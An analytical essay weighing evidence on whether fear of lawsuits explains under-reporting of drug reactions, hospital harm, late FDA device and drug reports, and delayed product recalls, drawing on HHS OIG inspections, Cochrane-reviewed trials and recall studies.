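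An earlier review of 45 studies, mostly from Europe, by López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) also found that knowledge and attitudes mattered far more than age, sex or profession. García-Abeijon and colleagues, whose team includes Herdeiro and Figueiras, conclude that little has changed since.

Fear of legal consequences appeared in 29 of the 45 studies in the 2009 review (64%) and 19 of the 65 in the later review (29%). The drop is hard to interpret because the research had meanwhile moved from Europe to Asia and Africa.

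### People who cannot be sued for malpractice

Patients are a partial control group because in many countries they can report drug reactions directly to the regulator without risking a malpractice suit. If fear of malpractice suits explained most underreporting, patients should have much less trouble reporting than doctors do.

Costa and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of why patients do not report and sorted the reasons using a version of the same list. Ignorance appeared in ten studies, and complacency and lethargy in six each. The list had a category for legal worries, but none of the studies recorded any. Patients cannot be sued for malpractice, yet they sent only 9% of all reports in 2014.

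Ignorance, complacency and lethargy can keep patients from reporting even though they face no malpractice risk. These reasons may not explain as much of doctors' failure to report. Patients know far less about reporting systems than doctors do, and some believe that reporting is the doctor's job. The share of patients who cited lethargy ranged from 3.7% to 17.1%, compared with an average of 33.3% among professionals, who have to fill in the form between appointments. Costa and colleagues also noted that professionals give a wider range of reasons, so doctors could share all of the patients' reasons and have a few more, including fear of lawsuits.

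The research on patients is weak as well. Costa and colleagues rated only six of the 13 studies as high quality. One was based on interviews with 15 people, and two large surveys had response rates of 6% and 6.5%. A better test would compare how often doctors and patients report the same reactions, but these studies collected reasons for not reporting rather than under-reporting rates.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

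Drug reactions are an imperfect test of whether fear of lawsuits discourages reporting, because a drug can harm a patient even when the doctor has made no mistake. Hospital harm includes more events that could lead to a malpractice suit. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much of this harm hospitals record.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) studied a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then examined 420 suspicious cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Inspectors asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. Hospitals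 answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, an under-reporting rate of 86%.

The inspectors also asked why the other events were missing. Hospital administrators said that staff had probably not seen 62% of all the events as reportable. Their explanations, as shares of all events, were that:

- there was no perceptible error (12%);
- the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%);
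- it was minor, or staff had put it right (11%);
- it was not on the hospital's list of events that staff must report (9%);
- it happens often (8%);
- the symptoms appeared after the patient went home (5%); or
- the patient had a history of similar events (4%).

They gave no reason for the remaining 2%. Fear of lawsuits isn't among the recorded reasons. At the 34 hospitals where inspectors interviewed administrators, staff had broad instructions to report every safety problem, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

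Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. These are the events where fear of liability could most easily have been the real reason, since staff presumably knew to report them. Even if fear explained all of them, removing it would have raised the reporting rate from 14% to 38%, and most of the harm would still have gone unreported.

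That calculation depends on the administrators being right about what their staff were thinking, and there are reasons to doubt them. They were explaining other people's silence to a federal inspector about two years after the event, and had little reason to volunteer that staff were afraid of lawsuits. A nurse who is worried about blame also has a motive to see a bleed as an expected side effect that doesn't need to be reported, and may sincerely believe it.

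HHS OIG acknowledged that hospitals might have withheld some reports from the inspectors out of concern about confidentiality and liability. If so, staff had filed more reports than the 14% figure suggests.

### Serious events and patient falls

The most serious events were no better reported. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 that caused permanent disability or death. The unreported cases included a death from septic shock after an infection caught in hospital, and four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, since these cases are the most likely to lead to one, and staff are unlikely to have thought the deaths too trivial to report. But staff can also mistake a fatal infection in a frail patient for the course of the illness.

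Fear of lawsuits is harder to reconcile with how staff report patient falls. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections and difficulty urinating. A family can sue over a broken hip at least as easily as over a urinary infection. Falls differ in that they are obvious, happen at a particular moment, and are often the focus of hospital training. This suggests that staff will report events that could lead to a lawsuit when they recognise them and know that the hospital wants them reported.

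### The 2025 count

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information on 266 of the 299 harm events that the inspectors had found. The hospitals had missed 49% of the 266, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had missed another 16%, so the under-reporting rate was between 49% and 65%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of the under-reporting to hospitals' narrow definitions of harm.

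Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a memo from HHS OIG's deputy inspector general, says this large drop from 86% suggests improvement, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The earlier one covered incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs, while the newer one also covers other kinds of surveillance. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, 54% turned up in reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Neither method needs a nurse or doctor to decide to file a report, so hospitals could have captured more harm even if their staff remained just as reluctant to report it.

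The reasons were much the same as before. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the fullest list:

- staff did not consider the event to be harm (46% of missed events);
- they could not distinguish it from the patient's underlying disease (20%);
- the hospital did not normally record such events (16%, though Fierce Healthcare gives 18%);
- the hospital's systems should have captured it (8%); and
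- it came to light after the patient was discharged (4%).

These are shares of the missed events, whereas the 2012 figures are shares of all events. Events that staff usually reported but had failed to report this time would have made up about 29% of the missed events in 2012. In 2025, hospitals said that their systems should have captured only 8% of the missed events. The questions were not identical, and the hospitals were answering in 2023 about patients who had left in 2018, so the drop may not be real. Still, both studies suggest that staff recognising a reportable event and keeping quiet could explain only a minority of the missed events. Fear could explain more if it also influences what staff recognise as reportable.

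Much of the harm would also have been a poor basis for a lawsuit. A patient suing for malpractice generally has to prove negligence, which is difficult when the harm was not preventable, and HHS OIG's physicians judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm events from 2018. Staff may still fear suits that would fail, as doctors in low-risk states apparently do, but a realistic fear of liability could apply to only some of the unreported harm.

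As in 2012, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures than other kinds of harm. Surgeons may have more to fear from lawsuits than most doctors, so this could reflect legal caution. It could equally be that surgeons expect complications and do not think of them as incidents.

### When a report has to leave the building

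*Few adverse events reported to state systems*, HHS OIG's follow-up to the first study, estimated that state rules required hospitals to report 12% of harm events to state authorities, but found that hospitals had reported only 1%. It attributed this mainly to hospitals' failure to identify the events rather than to "neglecting to report known events".

The newer figures show that hospitals also fail to pass on some events they have identified. Maxwell found that 15 of the 94 events hospitals had captured met federal or state requirements for outside reporting, but hospitals had reported only 5 of those 15. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. One of these patients had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue.

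Fear of legal consequences is a more plausible explanation here than at the bedside, because the hospital already knows about the event and is deciding whether to tell a regulator. But the hospitals gave other explanations. Some wrongly believed that an infection did not meet the federal criteria, and some could not establish whether they had reported the event. One hospital said a patient already had a bowel infection on admission, but the inspectors' physicians found that it developed more than three days later. The hospital may have misunderstood, or it may have had a financial motive, since Medicare adjusts payments to hospitals partly according to the harm they report. With only 15 events and no record of anyone's private reasoning, it is impossible to say how often each explanation is true.

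Patient safety organisations receive hospitals' reports under federal privilege, but continued uncertainty about the legal protections made some hospitals reluctant to share their data for national learning, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). Inspectors interviewed staff at five of these organisations and four hospitals, along with outside experts. Between 2010 and 2022, only 3 to 13 of these organisations a year sent anything to the national network of databases.

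Even here, differing data formats and duplicate reporting are obstacles alongside fear of lawsuits. Only 23 of the 44 organisations that said they worked with hospitals in 2023 collected data in the format the national network requires. Hospitals also complained of having to report the same event in different ways to different bodies, and one organisation said this burden directly limited what it could collect. Clearer legal protection might persuade some hospitals to share more of the harm they have recorded, but they cannot share harm they never recorded.

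## Trials that raised reporting without changing the law

Surveys and hospital inspections rely on people to explain why reports are missing. Researchers can avoid relying on these explanations by changing something other than the law, such as the reporting form or what doctors know, and counting the reports that follow. If doctors report more while facing the same risk of a lawsuit, fear of lawsuits was not enough on its own to prevent the additional reports.

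Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of this kind in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (2024), for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The studies covered reports of drug reactions and medication errors and had about 62,000 participants. Eight were randomised trials, six tracked reports before and after a change with no comparison group, and one compared hospital units without assigning them at random.

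The table gives the number of reports as a multiple of the usual number, with the range of plausible values (the 95% confidence interval) in brackets.

| What changed | Studies | Reports, as a multiple of usual | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, with a reminder card and a report form | 5 randomised | 3.0 (1.5 to 5.9) | Low |
| A hospital discharge form with added questions about drug reactions | 1 randomised | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.8) | Low |
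| Letters or emails | 2 randomised | 1.3 (0.4 to 3.9) | Very low |
| Pay for reporting, combined with teaching or fines | 2 before-and-after | 4.3 (0.3 to 56.8) | Very low |
| Report forms in bulletins and prescription pads, or a link in patient records | 2 before-and-after | 2.0 (1.3 to 2.9) | Very low |
| A redesigned electronic system for reporting errors | 1 before-and-after | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.8) | Very low |
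| Government rules added to pay and fines | 1 before-and-after | 1.4 (0.5 to 3.8) | Very low |
| A pharmacist on the ward looking for drug harm | 1 non-randomised | 11.1 (6.2 to 21.4) | Very low |

A "low" rating means the true effect could be substantially different from the estimate. Results rated "very low" are even less certain. For example, the estimate for pay is compatible with reports falling by two-thirds or rising 57-fold. None of the 15 studies tested legal protection, so the review cannot show whether it would work better or worse than teaching.

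The studies of fines and government rules are also poor tests of the argument, because they changed the consequences of not reporting. One hospital paid doctors 1% of their salary for reporting reactions and fined them 2% for failing to report one. The government later made reporting compulsory for reactions to antimicrobial drugs.

The study of a redesigned error-reporting system is more relevant to lawsuits than most of the others, because a medication error is a better basis for a malpractice claim than a reaction to a correctly prescribed drug. A hospital replaced its electronic form with one that had standard screens and drop-down menus, and error reports rose 1.8-fold after one year and 2.1-fold after two. But there was no comparison hospital, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the increase.

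The best evidence is for teaching, but the five trials are not fully independent. Largely the same researchers ran all five, in northern Portugal or Spain. Two are the doctors' and pharmacists' halves of a single Portuguese trial, and a third used the same areas. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues (2015) ran the Spanish trial, reported in *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*. Results also varied between the trials far more than chance would explain, which is one reason Shalviri and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

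### A one-hour session in northern Portugal

The fullest account of the main Portuguese trial is Herdeiro's doctoral thesis, *Improving Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Portuguese Health Professional* (2005). Before designing any teaching, Herdeiro compared 66 doctors who had reported a drug reaction with 331 who never had. Each doctor marked a line to show how far they agreed with each of 15 statements, and Herdeiro converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 10. Five beliefs from Inman's list were more common among doctors who had not reported, including that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge and that a doctor should report only when sure of the cause.

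The questionnaire also included the statement that reporting "puts my career at risk". The median answer was 1 out of 10. Doctors who agreed less were somewhat more likely to have reported, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a doubling of the odds of reporting, so they don't rule out an effect. Only about half of the non-reporters replied, and some doctors may have played down their fears because each questionnaire carried an identification number.

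Herdeiro built the teaching around the five beliefs. She divided the region into 15 areas, each with a main hospital and the surrounding health centres and pharmacies, and a computer picked four at random for teaching. She assigned whole areas rather than individuals to keep taught doctors from sharing the lessons with the comparison group. The four areas had 1,388 doctors, and the other 11, which carried on as usual, had 5,063.

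Between March and July 2004, Herdeiro visited the hospitals and health centres herself and taught doctors in groups of 10 to 20. She spoke for half an hour and then led a half-hour discussion. She covered the deaths and costs from drug reactions, explained why clinical trials miss rare ones, and went through the five beliefs. She also timed herself filling in a report form in front of the doctors to show how quick it was. Most doctors left with a form and a leaflet of the same colour.

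Only 47% of the doctors in the four areas attended, but Herdeiro's results include those who didn't. This avoids comparing keen volunteers with everyone else, though it understates the effect on those who attended.

Before the teaching, doctors in the four areas sent 0.63 reports per 1,000 doctors a month. In the year or so after it, they sent 8.35, while the rate in the comparison areas rose only from 0.94 to 1.21. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Herdeiro estimated that teaching had raised reporting 9.7-fold. The range of plausible values is wide (3.6 to 25.7) because doctors in the four areas sent only 14 reports before the teaching and 161 after it.

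Most of the effect faded quickly. Reporting was 23 times what it would otherwise have been in the first four months, 6.6 times in the next four, and 5.0 times in the four after that. In the last period it was 4.7 times, but by then the data were too limited to rule out no effect. Among pharmacists, reporting rose 20-fold at first and fell to about three times the expected level by the end.

A change in legal risk cannot explain why reporting fell, because Portuguese law was the same in the autumn of 2004 as in the spring. Doctors probably forgot or lost interest. Some of the early reports may also have been of older cases that the session brought to mind. Herdeiro describes a similar pattern in a Dublin study, in which reports rose about fivefold when staff had more forms and regular spoken reminders, then dropped rapidly once the reminders stopped, even though the forms were still available.

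Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues published the doctors' half of the trial in a leading American medical journal as *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The researchers registered the trial only in June 2006, two years after the teaching, according to the ISRCTN registry entry, *An educational intervention to improve adverse drug reactions reporting* (2006). This is a weakness because registration that late can't show which results they had planned to look for.

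More reports are useful only if they describe real reactions, but none of the 15 studies in the Cochrane review counted false reports. In the Portuguese study, assessors judged the drug to be the definite or probable cause in 71% of reports before the teaching (10 of 14) and 73% after it (118 of 161), which is reassuring.

### From a multiple to a share

Doctors report so few drug reactions that most would go unreported even if reporting rose fourfold. If 1,000 reactions occur and doctors report 5% of them, close to the usual estimate, a fourfold rise would increase the number of reports from 50 to 200. That would leave 800 reactions (80%) unreported, about 16% fewer than the original 950. With the threefold rise in the Cochrane review, 85% would remain unreported.

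The Portuguese rates show the same thing without any assumption about how many reactions occurred. Even after a nearly tenfold rise, the rate was 8.35 reports per 1,000 doctors a month, or about one report every ten years from the average doctor.

How much reporting can rise also depends on where it starts. A 23-fold rise from 5% of reactions would bring reporting to 115%, which is more reactions than occurred. Either Portuguese doctors had been reporting less than 5%, or the extra reports included old cases and mistaken suspicions. A hospital that already records half of its incidents could at most double its reporting.

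### Did the teaching calm legal fears?

Teaching could raise reporting by making doctors less afraid of lawsuits. In that case, the trials would support the usual explanation that this fear keeps incidents from being reported.

None of the five beliefs in Herdeiro's session was about the law. Legal worries could still have come up, because the discussion was open and the presentation mentioned Inman's list, which includes fear of a lawsuit. Herdeiro also told doctors that they could report a mere suspicion and that experts would assess the cause. That might have reassured doctors who had thought of a report as an admission of fault.

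But these doctors had little legal fear to begin with. Their median score for the statement about career risk was 1 out of 10, so a drop in fear is unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold rise in reporting. The report form is a more likely contributor. Reporting rose about 15-fold among doctors in the places where Herdeiro handed out forms and 4.5-fold where she did not, although she did not choose those places at random.

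Researchers could settle this by adding ten minutes on doctors' legal position to a random half of the sessions and keeping everything else the same. Any difference in reporting would then come from what the doctors believed about the law, since the law would not have changed.

Across the five trials, reports of serious reactions rose 3.3-fold and all reports rose 3.0-fold. If fear of lawsuits mainly suppressed reports of serious harm, teaching that left the law unchanged should have raised those reports less than others. Among the Portuguese doctors, serious reports did rise less (6-fold, compared with nearly 10-fold), but both figures are too uncertain to draw much from the difference.

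### Two remedies for the same silence

Legal fears may have discouraged reporting even if the teaching did nothing to ease them. Suppose a doctor reports a reaction only when the benefit she sees in reporting outweighs the bother and the legal worry combined. If she rates the benefit at 4, the bother at 3 and the worry at 2, she doesn't report. Teaching that raised her rating of the benefit to 6 would lead her to report, but so would legal protection that removed the worry, because the benefit of 4 would then outweigh the bother of 3.

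The trials therefore show that many doctors will report without any change in the law, but not whether changing the law would also have worked with those doctors. Teaching and legal protection may each close some of the same gap in reporting, so the shares they can close could add up to more than 100%.

The example also shows why results from Portugal may not carry over to the United States. If the doctor's legal worry were 5 instead of 2, she would still not report after the same teaching. Herdeiro noted that doctors in European surveys generally did not think reporting increased their liability, while American studies suggested greater concern about it.

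Some American programmes have produced large rises in reporting. Herdeiro cites one in Rhode Island after which doctors' reports rose more than 17-fold, and one in Mississippi that raised the monthly average from about 4 reports to 16.5. They relied on measures such as mailings, newsletters and talks, and Herdeiro mentions no new legal protection. Neither programme had a randomised comparison group, so the true effects may be smaller. Still, if fear of lawsuits were an absolute barrier for most American doctors, newsletters and talks should have achieved little.

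*Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a summary of the Cochrane review for American family doctors, lists the barriers to reporting as lack of awareness, lack of time, confusion over who should report, and missing information from patients. It concludes that these probably apply in American primary care too. The list doesn't include fear of lawsuits, but the summary is short, so the omission is weak evidence that this fear doesn't matter. Shalviri and colleagues do mention it among the possible reasons for not reporting.

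### The reports that were still missing

Most reactions still go unreported after teaching, but fear of lawsuits can't be assumed to explain all of them, because a one-hour session leaves other causes of underreporting in place too. More than half of the doctors in the Portuguese trial never attended. If their reporting stayed the same, each doctor who did attend sent about one report every five years, which is still very few. Some of them will have forgotten the session, and others will have been too busy to act on it.

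A doctor also has to recognise a drug reaction before she can report it. In the ward pharmacist study, the pharmacist joined the daily rounds, interviewed patients and read their charts, including after they had gone home. Recorded drug harm rose from 1.4 to 15.5 events per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). The study was not randomised, and the pharmacist's presence may have made doctors and nurses more willing to speak up. But much of the increase probably came from harm that nobody had noticed before, and fear of a lawsuit cannot explain why doctors didn't report that harm.

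## Filing and recall dates: how late manufacturers are

Doctors can usually choose whether to report a drug reaction, but American manufacturers of drugs and medical devices must report serious harm to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by a deadline. Filing dates show which companies missed it, regardless of the reasons given. Doctors often fail to report a reaction because they don't know about it, but a company that files late had, by its own account, already received news of the event, although the news may have reached only a technician who didn't see it as reportable.

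### Device reports to the FDA

A device manufacturer has 30 days to report after it learns that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could injure someone. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, which the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group, whose journal published the study, gives these results:

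| When the report arrived | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the manufacturer gave no valid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but that includes reports without valid dates. In some of those, the manufacturer claimed to have learned of the event after the FDA received the report. Only 600,497 reports, or 13.5% of the total, are known to be late. If all the reports without valid dates were also late, the share would be 29%.

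Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) sent more than half of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Of the 88,448 devices in the study, 13 accounted for a similar share. Large companies file more reports of every kind, which probably explains some of this concentration. But patients can sue small device makers too, so if fear of lawsuits were the main cause, we might expect late reports to be spread more evenly across the industry.

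Becton Dickinson's explanation has little to do with lawsuits. A spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the company filed the reports after an inspection in March 2020, when it went back through 2 million service records dating to 2018. If this explains all of its late reports, a single search of old records produced about 151,000 late reports, a quarter of the total. The company has an obvious interest in this account, since poor record-keeping sounds better than concealment. Fear of what its records contain can also give a company a reason not to search them.

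Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, as Schneider notes. Its manufacturer steadily filed other reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. It may have held them back until the recall made the problem public, or old complaints may have surfaced during the investigation that led to the recall. Alexander Everhart, who led the study, said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that companies might be "sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way".

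The study covers only reports that eventually reached the FDA, so reports that companies never filed aren't counted as late. Fear of lawsuits may matter most in those cases. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021, and an investigation by two news organisations found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

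### Deaths and lesser harms

In the device data, manufacturers were least likely to be late when reporting deaths. BMJ Group's counts imply that they filed 7% of death reports late (1,004 of 13,587), compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. If fear of lawsuits delays reports, companies should instead be slowest to report deaths.

This is weaker evidence against fear than it seems, because manufacturers often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive. If about 1,050 of the nearly 600,000 late injury and malfunction reports really concerned deaths, and none of the on-time ones did, death reports would be late as often as malfunction reports. A company that fears lawsuits might also misclassify a death on purpose.

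Drug manufacturers show the opposite pattern. They have 15 days to report reactions that are serious and unexpected (not mentioned on the drug's label). Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who later worked on the device study, examined 1.6 million of these reports from January 2004 to June 2014. Companies filed 160,383 of them (9.9%) late, including 40,464 that involved a death, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. They were late with 11.7% of reports involving a death and 9.3% of the others.

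Deaths were also more likely than other events to be reported after more than 90 days. Percentages in The Pharmaceutical Journal and in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) imply that 5.3% of deaths and 4.1% of other events took that long. Marinovic told Andrews that this was "exactly the opposite of what firms should be doing".

*Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA* (Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that companies reported about 12% of deaths and 9% of other events late, after adjustment for differences between the reports. According to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had told the company, and whether it filed on paper. MDedge doesn't list the company or the drug. If the researchers didn't adjust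 for those, a company that was slow with all its reports and sold drugs to very ill people could produce the same pattern without treating deaths differently.

The extra delay for deaths also explains only a small part of the lateness. If companies had reported deaths late only as often as other events, there would have been about 8,300 (5%) fewer late reports. Fear of lawsuits could have delayed reports of non-fatal reactions too, but comparing deaths with other events can't show whether it did.

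Karaca-Mandic suggested an innocent explanation, that companies may want to verify a death before reporting it. But the rules require companies to report within 15 days and send anything they learn later in follow-up reports. The researchers also saw no practical reason for delays of several months, since the FDA doesn't ask companies to judge whether the drug was the cause. China goes further, requiring a preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a drug may have caused and a full report within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

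The drug figures probably understate the delay, because companies supply the date they first heard of a reaction and decide whether to call it serious. Andrews reports that the FDA has sent letters accusing companies of manipulating both.

### What a late report costs

Companies need little reason to file late if they face no penalty for it. Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the drug study, said that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the 15-day deadline. Ten years later, in the device study, she and her co-authors warned that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate late reports.

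Private lawsuits may not add much to the cost of failing to report. Bexis (2025), who blogs about drug and device law from the defence side, argues that most states do not let people sue a company for failing to file a mandatory report with a government agency. Bexis also argues that in those states, federal law blocks private attempts to enforce the FDA's reporting rules. Plaintiffs can still sue over the injury itself.

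Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle federal charges over several drugs, including a charge that it withheld safety data about the diabetes drug Avandia. But these cases involved much more than missed deadlines, so a company that files six months late and is never accused of hiding anything has little reason to expect a similar penalty.

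When the consequences of being late are so minor, even a weak motive could be enough to cause a delay. A company might wait because its lawyers are nervous or because its complaints department is short of staff, and the filing date would be the same in either case.

### Three ways to time a recall

Recalling a product usually costs much more than filing a report, and the company has more control over the timing. American carmakers must file a recall within five business days of when they knew or should have known about a safety defect, according to *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a guide to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by the law firm Honigman. But a company can spend months deciding whether it has a defect.

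The length of a delay depends on which dates researchers compare. Suppose a company begins selling a pushchair in January 2023. In January 2024 a parent complains that a wheel came off. Engineers trace the fault to the axle in July, managers decide on a recall in September, and the company announces it in October. The announcement comes 21 months after the first sale and nine months after the first complaint, but the decision comes only two months after engineers find the defect.

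Researchers have used versions of all three measures:

- Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji (2022), in *Hazard severity and time to recall*, counted from the first sale of a toy to its recall. This includes time when nobody knew of a fault.
- Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, counted from the first report of a suspected car defect to the announcement.
- Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, counted from the date of awareness of a car defect to the recall decision. This can leave out months in which a company ignored complaints.

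Both car studies took their dates from written disclosures about the recalls. A company that fears a penalty could therefore make itself look faster by claiming to have discovered the defect later than it did. Astvansh and colleagues compiled dates for 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018. A senior official in NHTSA's recall division told them that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyse, so it may have had trouble telling which companies were habitually slow.

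### What slows a recall

Ni and Huang studied recalls by the six largest carmakers in the United States from 2000 to 2012. Recalls took longer when:

- someone outside the company made the first report;
- a supplier was responsible for the fault;
- the fault was in the design rather than the manufacturing; or
- more models were involved.

Companies that had carried out more recalls in the past were faster.

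Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the whole list well. When the first report comes from outside, the company is less able to keep the problem secret, so a company worried about punishment for concealment should hurry. When a supplier is responsible, the carmaker can share the blame. Yet both kinds of recall were slower, probably because engineers had to reproduce a fault they hadn't found themselves or get information from another company.

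The results for design flaws and the number of models are harder to interpret. A design flaw can affect every car built to that design, which increases the number of possible plaintiffs and the cost of repairs. It may also be harder to diagnose than a bad batch of parts. Any of these three factors could explain a slower recall.

An early study of toy recalls by Manpreet Hora and Hari Bapuji had a similar result. According to Georgia Tech, it found that companies took much less time to recall toys with manufacturing defects, such as lead, than toys with design defects, such as detachable magnets. A laboratory can test for lead before any child is hurt, but the danger of a loose magnet may become clear only after a child swallows one. Toy studies often measure the time to recall from the first sale, so some of the difference may come from companies detecting design defects later rather than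 taking longer to decide on a recall.

*Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) lists legal liability among the costs of a recall, alongside the recall itself, the remedy for customers and damage to the company's reputation. The study also found that toy companies took much longer to recall products than retailers and distributors did, according to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*. Toy companies have more to lose if people blame the design, but the risk is to their reputation as much as from lawsuits.

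Muralidharan and colleagues examined 833 toy recalls by 445 companies between 1988 and 2018. When the hazard was severe, recalls took longer for expensive toys, for design defects, and for companies that had recalled products before. Muralidharan told MacEwan University (2021) that companies that have been through a costly recall may be cautious about starting another. He said research on cars had found the opposite, with companies that had recall experience acting quickly on severe problems. Both industries face lawsuits over serious injuries, so liability alone can't explain why experience would have opposite effects in them. The studies' different measures of delay might explain some of the contrast.

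Carmakers time their recalls to limit the fall in their share price, according to University of Notre Dame research described by Roddel (2021). This delays some recalls and leads different companies to announce theirs close together. A company that announces soon after a competitor may attract less attention, but it can still face the same lawsuits from injured drivers, so the timing suggests concern about reputation more than fear of lawsuits.

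A study of 25 years of consumer product recalls found that new chief executives were more likely to announce a recall than longer-serving ones, according to Carrier Management (2022). George Ball, one of the researchers, thinks this is because new chief executives can blame their predecessors. Replacing a chief executive doesn't change how much the company owes to injured customers, so the result suggests that personal blame matters separately from the company's liability. But companies may also replace their chief executive when products are already going wrong, which would leave the new one with more to recall.

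### Lost sales or lawsuits

In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005), a preliminary draft of a theoretical paper, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar explains how liability could delay a recall. He argues that a recall reduces future claims by preventing further injuries, but also works as a public confession. People who used the product earlier learn that it may have caused their injuries, and some sue who otherwise would not have.

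An example with invented figures shows how this can keep a dangerous product on sale. A drug is worth $100 to each patient and sells for $100, but it causes each one $200 of expected harm, so it should come off the market. The manufacturer expects 10,000 more patients. A recall would therefore cost it $1 million in sales and save it at most $2 million in claims. But the drug also has 100,000 past patients. If the recall prompts them to bring more than $1 million in extra claims, an average of just over $10 per past patient, the company does better by waiting.

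Ben-Shahar's best example of a recall prompting lawsuits is Baycol, a cholesterol drug made by Bayer. Nobody had sued over it before the recall, and close to 15,000 people sued within a year of it. This supports the claim that manufacturers can be right to fear lawsuits after a recall. It doesn't show that the fear delayed the recall, and some patients might have sued anyway once the danger became widely known.

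His reasoning suggests that companies should be most reluctant to recall a product that has long been on sale, because more past customers could sue. *Before It's Too Late*, a later paper about recall delays, suggests the opposite. In its model, companies consider delaying when they notice a defect early, when publicity about a recall would hurt sales more, and when profits are high relative to the cost of the recall. A company that finds a defect early still has most of its sales ahead of it, and would lose them by recalling the product.

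The paper tests its model on data from the car industry and finds support for it. That suggests lost sales matter, at least for cars, but it doesn't rule out fear of lawsuits, since a company could worry about both.

Both papers also give reason to doubt that slow investigation is an innocent explanation for delay. In *Before It's Too Late*, a company that would consider delaying a recall puts less effort into investigating, and even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall. Ben-Shahar predicts that liability, too, discourages companies from researching the risks of products they already sell. A company may therefore delay a recall by investigating slowly, whether to protect sales or to avoid lawsuits.

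### Where legal exposure differs

No study seems to directly compare how long companies wait to report or recall with their exposure to product-liability suits. The device data allow a rough comparison because manufacturers are immune from many state lawsuits over devices that have the FDA's premarket approval, its most demanding review. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains this immunity, which the Supreme Court established in a 2008 ruling. Most devices that need this approval are in class III, the highest-risk group.

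Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% for class I, the lowest-risk group. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of late reports, class III reports should be more punctual, because manufacturers are partly immune from lawsuits over those devices. The higher late rate is only weak evidence against that explanation, because patients can still sue if a company broke federal requirements, and class III devices can do more damage when they fail. A few products could also be responsible for much of the difference, since 13 devices produced more than half of all late reports.

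A better test would compare filing dates before and after the ruling. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) made this comparison for approvals. They found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that device makers respond to changes in their legal exposure. They did not study whether manufacturers also reported harm sooner.

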